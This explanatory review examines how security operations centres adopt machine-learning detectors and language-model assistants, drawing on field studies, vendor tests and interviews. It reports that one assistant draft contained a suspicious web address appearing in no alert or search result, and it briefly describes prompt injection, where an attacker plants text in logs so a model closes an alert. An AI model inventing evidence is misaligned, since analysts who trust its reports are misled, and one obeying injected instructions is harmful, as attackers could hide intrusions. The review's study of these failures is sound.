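The researchers compared the assistant's drafts with the final reports for 108 tickets that analysts closed between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Analysts kept all or part of the text in 98 tickets (91 percent), reached the same verdict as the assistant in 72 (67 percent) and kept its recommendation in 74 (69 percent). They were therefore much more willing to use the assistant's account of the evidence than its judgement.

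The figure for recommendations makes the assistant look better than it was, because a draft with a benign verdict recommended no action and left the analyst nothing to remove:

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Recommendation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 10 |

In the other 70 tickets, analysts kept only 36 recommendations, or about half. They replaced the rest with no action and never added a stronger response than the assistant had proposed.

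These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Analysts saw the draft before they reached their own verdicts, so it may have influenced them, and no independent expert reinvestigated the tickets. In seven tickets, the assistant's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues considered only one of these a clear mistake by the assistant. Most of the others depended on how much weight to give a clean record for the outside address, and in four of them the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

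### Screenshots and the cost of checking

At first, the assistant's drafts described its search results in words. Analysts were reluctant to use them, even when the descriptions were correct, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. On 28 May, the researchers changed the software so that it also opened the web page for each search and attached a screenshot.

The assistant had been available for more than four weeks before this change, but only three of the 108 tickets date from that period. The researchers scored how similar each draft was to the final report. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50 percent, because it mentions the same addresses and events. The median score rose from 50.0 to 96.7 percent.

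Three tickets are far too few to establish what normal use looked like before the screenshots. Other things changed as well. Analysts gained experience, some wrote their own instructions for the assistant, and the researchers added a new default report layout in July. The median similarity was 98.2 percent for tickets under analysts' own instructions and 69.8 percent under the original ones. Analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, and three people closed 100 of the 108.

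Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the 105 later tickets, which is better evidence that the screenshots mattered. Banstola and colleagues argue that the images made the drafts easy to verify. A language model can generate a fake search result, but separate software captured the screenshots from the original pages. An analyst could look at the image instead of repeating the search.

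Convenience may explain part of the effect. Analysts at this centre always put screenshots in their reports, so the new feature also saved them from making their own. The study cannot separate this benefit from that of being able to check a claim.

A genuine screenshot can also support a wrong conclusion. In the case where the assistant was clearly mistaken, the alert linked to a known malware sample as background information. The assistant treated the sample as if someone had found it on the university's machine, and looked it up on VirusTotal. A screenshot of that page would correctly show that the file was malicious, but nothing connected the file to the machine. The analyst had to read the original alert to notice the mistake.

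Another draft included a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address looked like the other evidence in the draft, and the analyst learned it was made up only by asking where it had come from.

### The knowledge that is not in the logs

The assistant classified 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 were about Cloudflare tunnels. At this university, students run their own devices and often have ordinary reasons to set up a tunnel. The analysts knew this, but the assistant could not find it in any system it searched.

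For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations who had experience with language models. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. About half of the interviewees blamed unreliable output on missing context, and some said their own centres could not supply the right data. The interviewees were security specialists rather than experts on language models, so they may have misjudged the causes of some errors.

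A team can write some of this knowledge down, but a careless instruction can hide real attacks. One analyst in the university study told the assistant that nothing ending in the university's domain was malicious. That would prevent many pointless warnings, but it would also suppress warnings about a university server that an attacker had taken over. An instruction to treat all tunnels as harmless would defeat the purpose of the rule. The analysts run the same risk when they habitually close tunnel alerts themselves, and the study could not check whether they had missed an attacker among the students.

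### Explanation, verification or accuracy?

There is good evidence that accuracy matters most when a tool acts by itself. People let spam filters and malware scanners block messages and files without an explanation because the verdicts are usually right. Mink's interviewees would abandon a tool with too many false positives, and they would still have lost time on each false alarm even if the tool explained it clearly.

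For alerts that a person has to handle, the effort of checking seems to be the more immediate obstacle. Attacks are rare, and the records often lack the information needed to tell whether an alert is a real attack, so an analyst has to check most alerts regardless of the detector's published accuracy.

An assistant saves an analyst time if *c* + *qT* is less than *T*, where *T* is the time the analyst needs to handle a ticket alone, *c* is the time needed to check a draft, and *q* is the share of drafts the analyst has to discard and redo. One analyst in the university study estimated that an ordinary ticket took about 15 minutes by hand, and analysts there discarded the text of 10 of 108 drafts. At those rates, checking a draft has to take less than about 13.6 minutes. An analyst who checks drafts by repeating every search will save little or nothing, even if every draft is correct.

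The three main users believed the assistant saved them time. Banstola and colleagues estimate the saving at 30 to 50 percent, but they had no measured times for tickets handled without the assistant, so the estimate depends on what the analysts remembered or guessed.

Explanations help an analyst if they make checking faster, as the chain of events in *PROVEX* might, but the Sandia tool's list of influential features gave analysts one more thing to interpret. Explanations could also do harm if they lead analysts to skip the check. Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted a model to give its reasoning and sources. However, one warned that cited sources are not always reliable, and another had noticed that a model's reasoning can sound right when its answer is wrong. Interviewees worried most that relying too heavily on language models could lead them to miss real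 attacks.

The studies so far do not show how much each obstacle contributes, because none of them varied accuracy, explanation and evidence separately. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while the researchers vary whether the model supplies reasoning, sources or a confidence level. The experiment would need to include wrong verdicts with convincing explanations, and to measure both the attacks analysts miss and the time they save.

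## Who decides, who gains and who answers for mistakes

Banstola and colleagues point out that an analyst who closes an alert has to answer for that decision even if an AI tool supplied wrong information. The outcome was also shaped earlier by the researchers who published the method, the vendor who turned it into a product, and the manager who bought it. All of them can benefit from a detector even if it later makes the analyst's work harder.

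### What research rewards

A paper on a learned detector usually has to offer something new and beat earlier methods on a benchmark. If the detector would fail on a real network, its inventors may never find out, because few people try to run it there. Anyone who does try has to deal with the failure. In interviews for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a data scientist complained that many papers explore a "cool rabbit hole" and rarely consider whether anyone could use the technique in practice. An engineer said that reproducing published results was "never straightforward".

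Saxe (2016), who built learned security models for a living, described what this work requires outside academia in *Assymetry*, a post to a security mailing list. Saxe thought much of the skill lay in choosing suitable problems. Malware detection is suitable because new examples keep arriving, whereas hardly anyone has enough examples to train a model to predict which employee will sell trade secrets. Saxe also cared almost only about how a model performed at extremely low false positive rates, and had never seen a method from another field work well without changes. A researcher trying to raise the score on a standard benchmark can skip most of this work.

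The abstract of CPS-VO's *Panel*, a discussion of machine learning and security, describes "deep distrust" among researchers as well, partly because they had no consistent way to benchmark defences.

### Claims that buyers cannot check

Vendors need sales, and buyers usually have to decide whether to buy a product before seeing how it performs on their own networks. Saxe was willing to bet that some products claimed to predict which employees would betray their employers. Ten years later, Banstola and colleagues found little documentation beyond marketing material on how vendors' AI assistants for security centres work.

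In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) tested such claims for an organisation that wanted to know which malware detectors were worth buying. They met 22 sales and technical representatives and chose four leading products. Two run on individual computers, one using only signatures and the other only machine learning. The other two use learned models to look for malicious files in network traffic. One examines files without running them, and the other runs them in a sandbox.

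The researchers sent 2,554 malicious and 982 harmless files across an isolated test network. The malware included 403 programs made so that no vendor could have seen them before, and 199 "polyglots", files that are valid as two types at once, such as a picture and a Java program.

| Detector | All malware detected | New programs detected | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, on the computer | 34% | 3% | 0% |
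| Learned, on the computer | 34% | 49% | about 3% |
| Learned, on the network, without running files | 55% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Learned, on the network, running files | 54% | 55% | 0.7% |

The learned products caught more than ten times as many new programs as the signature product, which supports the vendors' main selling point. But the learned product that ran on the computer missed every malicious PDF, Office and Java file. All four products missed every polyglot file, and together they caught only 67 percent of the malware.

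All four products had a precision of at least 95 percent, which Bridges and colleagues describe as nearly perfect, but 72 percent of the test files were malicious. When the researchers estimated the cost of using each product, they assumed a more realistic share of 1.16 percent. At that share, the error rates in the table imply a precision of about 12 percent for the learned product that runs on the computer, and about 9 and 47 percent for the two network products. Ordinary files might cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers deliberately included harmless programs that another research tool often misjudged.

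Their cost estimate for a network of 1,000 computers over one year used figures of about $70 to triage an alert, $280 to respond to a real one and up to $2,000 for the damage from each piece of malware. The total was $2.10 million for the signature product and $2.39 million for the learned product that ran on the computer. Both missed about two thirds of the malware, so most of the difference came from the learned product's false alarms, which cost about $256,000. The learned products became the better choice if new or unusual malware made up more than a couple of percent of the total and did much more damage than the rest, so a buyer has to guess what future attacks will be like.

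In *AI ATAC 1*, Bridges, Weber and colleagues (2023) report a larger test, for the US Navy, of eight detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. They put each file on a fresh virtual machine, waited about 90 seconds, opened it and waited again. The four learned products for individual computers caught between 45 and 51 percent of the malware, while the two signature products caught 49 and 65 percent. On new programs, the learned products caught between 28 and 46 percent and the signature products about 4 percent. The signature products did better overall because 98 percent of the malware came from public sources, so vendors could already have written signatures for it.

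False alarms were less of a problem than in the first test. The worst of these four learned products flagged about 0.4 percent of harmless files. If 1.16 percent of all files were malicious, about 57 percent of the files it flagged would be malicious.

Commercial testers report much better results. In April 2022, the testing company AV-TEST gave 17 of 20 products full marks for protection and put the industry's average detection rate for new malware at 99.8 percent. Bridges and colleagues suspect that such tests are too easy, but their own tests may have been too hard. In the first, the products had no internet connection, which many products use to check unfamiliar files with the vendor's servers. In the second, the researchers made little effort to check that the malware did anything harmful when opened.

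A buyer cannot easily tell which figures are more accurate, and the independent tests do not name the products. For the first test, vendors lent their software on condition that the results stayed anonymous. The Navy's challenge had a similar rule, according to *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2022). A vendor whose product did badly therefore had little reason to fear losing customers. A buyer could run its own trial, but would need suitable malware, a safe place to run it and staff who can interpret the results.

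### Teams that rarely work together

Few people know both machine learning and security well. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies rarely defend their models against attacks such as evasion and poisoning. Nearly half had not heard of these attacks, and only one had implemented a defence.

One reason was that nobody had asked them to, and clients, managers and training courses seldom mentioned the subject. The main exception was a data scientist in defence intelligence, who regularly saw such attacks and had to persuade data suppliers that the attacks were real.

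Some interviewees also misjudged the risk. One worked for a company that let customers query its models, and believed an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to create an adversarial example. But an attacker can often create one just by sending queries and studying the answers.

Even those who understood the problem often thought it was someone else's job, naming security programmers, the IT department or the company's owner. One described the security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. The people who collected data and the people who trained models were often separated too. That makes poisoning harder to notice, because bad examples planted by an attacker during collection may not cause errors until the model is in use.

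Defences also compete with other priorities. One interviewee estimated that a company would need three or four specialists at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Some defences make a model less accurate, and another interviewee thought a bank would refuse this because accuracy affects its profits.

Most of these people worked on things like sales forecasts and property prices, and the researchers recruited them through a freelancing site. The study therefore does not show that antivirus companies neglect their models. Leaving a sales forecast undefended may even be sensible, since companies have reported few attacks on models. But most interviewees left their models undefended without assessing the risk.

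Security centres also lack expertise in machine learning. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that centres did not have the skills to adapt a language model to their own work, and an engineer who used such models every day admitted not fully understanding them. A centre that buys a machine-learned detector may have nobody who can question the vendor's test results.

### Useful for writing, feared for deciding

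Analysts have partly bypassed the usual purchasing process for language models, because they can open a public chatbot without asking anyone. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that employees had forwarded data to their private email accounts so they could paste it into ChatGPT.

The 25 interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026. Participants listed possible uses for language models, ranked them by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. Reports and summaries ranked high on both. One centre was testing automated report writing at the time of the interview and later adopted it for regular use.

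Most participants rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," said one, who tested defences by attacking them. But a company with more than 150,000 employees had automated part of its response to "impossible travel" alerts. Another centre had used a model to examine more than 300 phishing emails that had got past its filters, and its analyst was pleasantly surprised by the results.

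The participants rated over-reliance as the greatest risk. One manager expected people to skip a check because the model had been right so far, then skip more, until the model was making decisions nobody had agreed to hand over. A few admitted they did not always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure and fatigue, among other things, and some thought analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with software.

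It is also unclear who is formally responsible for mistakes. One security chief asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would answer for a language model's mistake. The chief added that a customer whose files criminals had encrypted would want accountability. Robin Lowe, a Canadian naval communicator, had raised much the same question about learned intrusion detectors in the 2016 mailing-list discussion that Saxe joined.

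Many participants nevertheless felt they had to adopt language models to keep up with competitors and attackers. "There's no turning back now," said one engineer. Safeguards lagged behind adoption. Nearly all participants suggested giving the model relevant documents from the organisation, but only one reported doing so. Almost all thought that running models on an organisation's own hardware would prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services.

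The participants were volunteers who had already used language models, and most worked in Western Europe. Asking them to design an ideal workflow around a language model may also have made them more enthusiastic. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* that small samples like this are common because security staff are busy and bound by confidentiality. Their own study compared language models with only six security professionals.

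### Checking old opinions against newer results

Some of Thurner's participants made sweeping statements about what language models cannot do. One analyst said the models could not detect alerts they had not been trained on, and an engineer said they could not catch skilled attackers who use their own tools. Some called deciphering deliberately obscured code an "unsolvable problem" for language models. The study did not test these opinions, and the models were changing quickly.

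*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models triage alerts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through a working security monitoring system. This produced 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. For each alert, a model had to search the records and decide whether to close it or pass it to an analyst.

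At first, the results seemed to support the sceptics. The researchers tried five common ways of organising a model's work, and even the best missed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. Models often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. With one method, the model dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search found something. Asking a model to review its own verdicts made the results worse. In one case, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

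The researchers then built AIDA, a system that divides the work differently among three agents. The first plans the searches and commits to a verdict. The second looks for contradictions and missing evidence without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. The third makes the decision or asks for more evidence, and it needs a stronger case to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. AIDA missed only 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts.

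AIDA used the same model as the five earlier methods, an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, so the model had not been the main obstacle. A small model that anyone can download did almost as well. The general claim that language models cannot triage alerts without special training is therefore wrong. The models tested were also far from the best available in late 2026.

The test was easier than it looks, however, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have picked those rules without knowing which alerts were attacks, but AIDA's result still does not show that it would cope with more varied attacks. The researchers had also designed AIDA after studying mistakes on the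 same alerts. They did not test whether a model can decipher obscured code or recognise an attacker's custom tools.

A model can also reach a correct verdict after a poor investigation. *SIR-Bench* (2026) warns that a model may just restate the alert, or reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Its 794 test cases therefore check whether the model found specific facts that were not in the alert.

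### When software should act first

The main argument for automation is that security teams cannot look at every alert. According to a figure cited in *AgentSOC* (2026), nearly 70 percent of alerts receive no further investigation. Without a machine's decision, those alerts would usually get no decision at all, rather than a careful human one.

Speed also matters. In the database break-in at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, software might have disconnected the machine hours before an analyst recognised the attack, but it would have needed to pick out the important alert from thousands of others.

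Two of the analysts Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about automatic responses. One considered them too risky, while the other thought delay was the greater danger, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Both could be right about different actions, because the threshold rule given earlier weighs the cost of acting on a false alarm against the damage that acting prevents. Suppose waiting for an analyst would allow $5,000 of damage. If wrongly locking an account costs $50, software should lock it whenever the probability of an attack is above about 1 percent. If wrongly disconnecting a server costs $20,000, software should disconnect it only when the probability is above 80 percent.

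People should therefore make the decisions that are hard to reverse or that depend on knowledge missing from the records. Software that can act also needs broad permissions, which makes it an attractive target. Several of Thurner's participants worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. An attacker who can write to a log might use this to get an alert closed.

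*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* calls for tools that strengthen analysts' judgement instead of bypassing it. But analysts need time to use that judgement. If they have only seconds for each alert and approve whatever the software suggests, the organisation has automated the decision while leaving analysts to answer for mistakes.

### Caution or habit?

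Saxe described two camps, one convinced that machine learning could replace every other security method and the other that it was "snake oil". People could hold either view without examining a particular tool.

Distrust is justified when a team can identify a specific error that it could not detect or tolerate. A team that rarely learns about missed attacks has good reason not to let a new tool close alerts without human review. A buyer whose staff constantly exchange PDF files would have been right to reject the machine-learned product that missed every malicious PDF.

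Distrust is more likely to be habit when a team demands more of a learned tool than of the rules it already uses. In *Beyond the Hype*, the signature product missed about 97 percent of the new programs. A team that relies on signatures alone has little reason to reject a learned product for missing half of them, unless the learned product's false alarms do more harm than its extra detections prevent. Trust can also become a habit, as when analysts stop checking an assistant that has usually been right.

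A team can judge a tool on evidence rather than habit by running it for a while without acting on its verdicts. False alarms will soon become obvious, but missed attacks are harder to measure. If 1 in 1,000 of the alerts the tool would close is part of an attack, analysts would have to recheck about 3,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours. Testing with staged attacks takes less time because the team already knows the right answers, though a tool that catches a hired tester may still miss a stealthier intruder.

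Analysts are unlikely to have 500 spare hours for the checking, so a manager who wants a tool to close alerts by itself has to pay for that work. The manager should also sign off on letting the tool do so, because the analyst on shift cannot reasonably answer for alerts that no one was asked to read.

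## How researchers and security teams have worked together

Researchers rarely have access to a working network, and security teams rarely have time to study new tools, so each can help the other. Their cooperation has ranged from a few days of talks to years of fieldwork inside security operations centres.

### Meetings at Dagstuhl

In September 2012, 29 people met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, to discuss machine learning in computer security. According to the attendance list in Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, 24 came from universities. The other five worked at Google, Microsoft, the music service SoundCloud, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. The list does not include a security operations centre, though some of these five may have known security operations well.

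One working group discussed how practitioners were using machine-learned tools, and participants kept returning to people's reluctance to use machine learning in security. They wanted methods that were easier to interpret, and ways for operators to guide the learning and catch its mistakes. Rieck, who attended, had asked for much the same a year earlier.

The organisers then wrote a manifesto, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), which describes the workshop as a meeting of researchers from the two fields. Its abstract lists attack detection, malware analysis and especially learning methods with provable security guarantees among the research priorities. It also lists possible applications outside security, such as plagiarism detection and copyright enforcement, but does not mention practitioners or how a security team might adopt a tool.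 In a separate report, Joseph and colleagues write that leading researchers in secure learning gave the workshop's 22 invited talks.

At Dagstuhl's 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, five of the 24 participants worked for companies: Google, Facebook, Huawei, NortonLifeLock and Robust Intelligence. According to conference slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, practitioners' views were more prominent this time because the seminar opened with Grosse's survey of people who work with machine learning.

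Practice influenced some working groups more than others. In the Dagstuhl seminar report, five university researchers propose six requirements for explanations of a model's verdicts. For example, a method should always give the same explanation for the same input, and removing the features it identifies should make the model much less accurate. The group recognises that people expect an account of events rather than a list of important bytes, but none of its requirements is that an analyst be able to act on the explanation.

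Another group, with members from Google, Facebook and NortonLifeLock, discussed how to measure the difficulty of attacking a model. They agreed that the number of queries an attacker sends would be a useful measure in most cases, because the other resources an attack takes are hard to quantify. Two of them, David Freeman and Kevin Roundy, then helped write *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The paper used the results of a phishing competition to show that counting queries leaves out much of the time and skill an attack takes.

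That paper is the seminar's clearest result on this subject. Dagstuhl also lists a paper on poisoning web-scale training data and one on practitioners' views of the EU's AI Act. The meeting brought together people who could describe how large companies defend their systems and people with time to analyse and publish that information. It did not give the academics continuing access to those systems, and a seminar cannot make a company try its recommendations.

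### Places to publish practical work

Researchers also need somewhere to publish what they learn from practitioners. Apruzzese told the 2022 seminar that reviewers accept papers that barely describe the standard datasets, because they already know them well, but are more critical of experiments on unfamiliar data. Leading security conferences had rejected one of Apruzzese's papers four times. Reviewers repeatedly complained that details about the datasets were missing, although they were in the appendix. This is one researcher's account of one paper, but it describes an incentive to keep using old benchmarks.

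Several specialist venues are more open to such work. AISec is a long-running workshop held alongside a leading security conference, and CAMLIS, the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security, draws many speakers from companies. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, first met in February 2023, where Apruzzese and colleagues presented *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. In 2026, the organisers of RAISE's *Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems* invited experience reports from industry, including negative findings.

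Negative findings are especially valuable because a company that abandons a detector after a trial has little reason to tell anyone. But a workshop can publish a report on the trial only if the company allows someone to write it.

Researchers and practitioners have written some papers together. *The Role of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Apruzzese, Laskov and colleagues, 2022) has authors from a university, the companies Montimage and S2 Grupo, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They described the use of machine learning in security as still at an early stage, and blamed this on research that did not make clear what role machine learning should play.

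### Companies that release data

A company can help many researchers at once by publishing a dataset, as the security company Endgame did with EMBER. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes a much larger collection that the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released in 2020. The collection has features and labels for nearly 20 million Windows files, and information about vendors' detections of the malware at the time of collection. It also includes about 10 million malicious programs, which the companies "disarmed" by setting two fields in each file's header to zero. Researchers can extract new features from these files, which they could not do with EMBER's published features alone.

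The extra size lets researchers measure the very low false positive rates that security teams need. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) used both collections for this purpose. The 2018 version of EMBER has 100,000 harmless files in its test set, while SOREL-20M has about 2.8 million. A detector that wrongly flags 1 harmless file in 100,000, the rate Axelsson's example called for, would raise one false alarm on average on EMBER. About 37 percent of the time it would raise none and seem perfect. On SOREL-20M it would raise about 28, enough to estimate its false positive rate reasonably well.

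The releases also made methods easier to compare. Harang and Rudd supplied trained models with their code, and Joyce and colleagues released 14 models with EMBER2024. A researcher without industry contacts can start from the same data and models as everyone else.

But the information flows mainly from the company to the researchers. The researchers get files and labels, but they do not learn which false alarms customers complained about or why an analyst ignored a correct verdict. The company may never learn whether a method that did well on its data would help its product. Network intrusion detection also has no obvious equivalent dataset, because traffic is usually too private to publish.

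Sommer and Paxson suggested in 2010 that instead of giving researchers the data, its owner could run their program on it and send back the results. The TREC spam track did this with private mail. A company doing the same with network traffic would first have to check that the program was safe, find a computer to run it on, and make sure that the results did not reveal anything confidential. Its analysts would still have to spend time investigating the alerts.

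### Asking companies what they would use

In *Are we there yet?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) asked industry why provenance graphs (maps of activity on a computer) had not spread in endpoint detection and response, despite being popular in academic research. The graphs would show a security team how an attack began and what it led to, rather than a set of separate alarms.

The researchers interviewed ten technical managers for half an hour each. Five worked for organisations that use endpoint products, including ByteDance and Peking University, and five for vendors, including Tencent and Trend Micro. All ten thought graph-based systems were more effective than conventional ones, mainly because their results were easier to interpret. Two of the user organisations and two of the vendors had already adopted graph-based systems. Two managers said new analysts could learn to read most of the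 graphs in one or two weeks.

The others held back mostly because of the burden of running the systems. Eight managers ranked the slowdown of the protected computers as the most important factor, and the other two chose the number of alarms. Only two listed accuracy at all, and both ranked it fifth.

Dong and colleagues attribute this to how managers choose products. The total cost of a product is the expected loss from attacks plus the cost of operating it, but nobody can observe the expected loss directly, so a manager tries the product in a test environment. If it detects enough attacks, the manager treats the expected loss as fixed and compares only operating costs. Suppose one product misses 5 percent of the test attacks and costs $300,000 a year to run, while another misses 10 percent and costs $200,000. If both detect enough attacks to pass, the manager will choose the second.

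This is a reasonable shortcut if the test attacks resemble real ones. If they are too easy, as in many of the academic tests described earlier, both products will pass and the manager will ignore a difference that matters.

The researchers then asked security engineers how much overhead they would accept for each factor, and set the limits at the most common answers from 37 valid questionnaires. They ran three academic systems, the rule-based HOLMES and the learned detectors ProvDetector and UNICORN, on data from more than 300 computers belonging to ten customers of a security company.

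| Measure | Limit | HOLMES | ProvDetector | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server memory per computer | under 20 MB | 84 MB | 240 MB | 219 MB |
| Items in the graph for each alarm | under 50 | 81 | 5 | 17,853 |
| Alarms per computer per day | under 0.1 | 12.1 | 56.3 | 0.13 |

UNICORN and ProvDetector would both give analysts far too much work. For 300 computers, the limit is 30 alarms a day. UNICORN would raise about 39, which is close, but an analyst would have to search nearly 18,000 items to understand each one. ProvDetector's graphs are small enough to read, but it would produce almost 17,000 of them a day.

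Memory was a problem too. A manager at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, described trying to use provenance graphs for a customer with 1,200 computers. Each computer took up 800 MB of the server's memory, which ran out after 40 computers. Covering all 1,200 would have taken 960 GB, compared with 24 GB at the limit the engineers chose.

The software that collects the data can also slow down the computers it monitors. The engineers wanted a slowdown of less than 3 percent, but in the worst case, on a machine with a single processor, a common collector called Auditd made a web server take about nine times as long to handle each request. The effect was much smaller on larger machines and for programs that mostly do calculations. Of 20 academic papers that Dong and colleagues reviewed, 19 did not measure this slowdown, and none reported the number of alarms per computer per day.

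Accuracy does matter to these managers, seven of whom, out of ten, complained about too many false alarms. Because attacks are rare, the number of alarms a day depends mostly on the false positive rate, so a manager who limits alarms is also asking for accuracy. The managers preferred to count alarms because they can use the count to work out how many analysts they need.

The study gave researchers concrete targets. Orthrus, a later detector designed to flag fewer items, addresses one of them. But the targets came from a small group, and the questionnaire's answer choices depended on what the ten managers had said. Most of the companies interviewed were Chinese, and one of the researchers worked at Sangfor, one of the vendors interviewed. The respondents were managers and engineers who already knew the technology, so the results may not reflect the views of analysts who would have to read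 the graphs.

### Researchers who join the team

Researchers can learn more by doing security work themselves than by interviewing people, who report only what they think to mention. Sundaramurthy and colleagues, who pioneered this approach in security operations, spent three and a half years studying several sites. They found that the work depended on informal coordination as much as on technical tools, and that analysts often faced conflicting demands from tools, procedures and managers' expectations. They concluded that researchers need to work inside the team to produce useful innovations, because much of what analysts know is not written down.

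*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes an attempt to apply this approach to language models. Two doctoral students in computer science joined the security centre of a multinational company for six months in 2025. They attended training and meetings, watched analysts work and did some of the same tasks. Their 18 participants included analysts, the centre's director, the company's security chief and members of neighbouring teams.

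The whole team worked remotely, so the students could not learn by sitting next to someone. They relied on video calls, shared screens, and an insider who introduced them and vouched for them. At first, mentioning this person or copying them into a message was enough to get a request approved.

The work followed a model with four phases, which the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka developed and Sundaramurthy and colleagues adapted to building security tools. It explains how know-how that people cannot easily put into words can end up in a tool. One of the students' projects, which helped analysts search the company's logs, shows how it works:

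1. **Socialisation.** The students learned by working alongside analysts. They found that investigating an alert often meant writing a complicated search in the query language of the log system.
2. **Externalisation.** They put what they had learned into words, by writing down the steps of an investigation and asking analysts where they got stuck.
3. **Combination.** They built the written knowledge into a tool. When an analyst describes a search, the software finds the three most similar examples in its collection and gives them to a language model, which writes a new query.
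4. **Internalisation.** Analysts use the tool until it becomes part of how they work. They may also notice new problems, which start the cycle again.

Hahn and colleagues propose a change to the last phase for language models. A conventional tool applies the knowledge someone has put into it, but a language model generates new text each time, and that text may be wrong. Analysts at the company therefore treated the output as a suggestion. They considered whether they could check it quickly, whether similar requests gave similar results, and whether the model saved more work than it created.

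The model helps organise fieldwork, but the study did not test it against another explanation. The model also fits cases where analysts reject a tool, since one can always say the know-how did not get through one of the phases.

### Three tools and their setbacks

The first version of the search tool worked poorly. Nearly all of its examples came from the security vendor's website, and the students had written only one, about repeated login failures. Requests unlike that one produced poorer queries. The tool also could not read the details of an alert, so it left parts of the query generic or filled them with invented values. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work. They had similar trouble with the vendor's own AI query builder, which had little information about the company's logs.

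The students added a separate box where analysts could paste log entries. They also asked analysts for examples from real investigations. The analysts were busy and sent few examples until the students explained the benefits to the centre's director, who told analysts to contribute. After these changes, analysts said they used the tool more often.

A second tool was meant to find computers that had stopped reporting to the company's security platform, look up who was responsible for each one and draft an email to that person. Analysts did this repetitive job by hand, using data from several systems. But the students' original proposal to the company's AI governance team had not asked to let the language model fetch data from internal systems. They discussed safeguards with the team but did not get a second proposal approved, so analysts still had to supply the data themselves. The model also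 ran slowly because the students could get only part of one graphics processor.

The third tool drafts reports on the causes of an incident. An analyst uploads the records, and the language model describes what happened, ranks the likely causes and suggests what to do next. Its instructions require it to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing at missing facts. The students had few old reports to learn from, because the company wrote formal ones only for serious incidents. They tested the tool on real incidents and revised it after watching analysts use it. One new recruit used it regularly to decide how to start investigations.

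The company's rules on confidential data required all three tools to run on its own infrastructure. The students chose Mistral 7B, a small model, after testing several on five sample requests. It was far weaker than the best commercial models, but it had access to local examples that those models did not. Its success suggests that access to the right information mattered more than general ability. Banstola and colleagues' work with a university's analysts also suggests this.

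### Did cooperation cause adoption?

Hahn and colleagues credit building the tools together with analysts for the change from scepticism to sustained use. There is some direct support for this, since the two main improvements to the search tool came from watching people use it, and an outside developer might not have learned about the problems they fixed. One participant had never seen outsiders build tools with the team in this way.

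But the study cannot separate this cause from others. The company also had two programmers working on its problems for months, and a hired developer with a good specification might have produced something similar. The director told analysts to supply examples, which may also have encouraged them to use the tool. The company had agreed to take part and had an enthusiastic insider, so it was probably more open to new tools than most.

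Another possible reason is that analysts had little choice. One of them pointed out that they could not put the company's alerts into ChatGPT, so the students' tools may have been their only way to use a language model on confidential data. They might have welcomed any approved alternative to ChatGPT.

The evidence for adoption is also thin. It consists mainly of the students' observations and comments from people who had worked with them for months. The students both built the tools and analysed the interviews, so they had a stake in the outcome, and some participants may have been too polite to criticise the tools. The study doesn't report how often people used each tool or how much time it saved. In follow-up conversations, one analyst said the tool had helped after a month's holiday, and another used it only when needed. These comments show that some use continued after the students left,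 but not for how long or among how many people.

Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that results from one centre may not apply elsewhere. They build on earlier fieldwork, but three of them had worked with Sundaramurthy, so the two projects are not fully independent.

A better experiment would compare two randomly assigned groups of centres. In one group, researchers would join the team and build tools with the analysts. In the other, developers would spend the same amount of time building tools from a written list of requirements. The experimenters could then measure how much the shared work added by counting how often the analysts used the tools a year after the researchers and developers had left.

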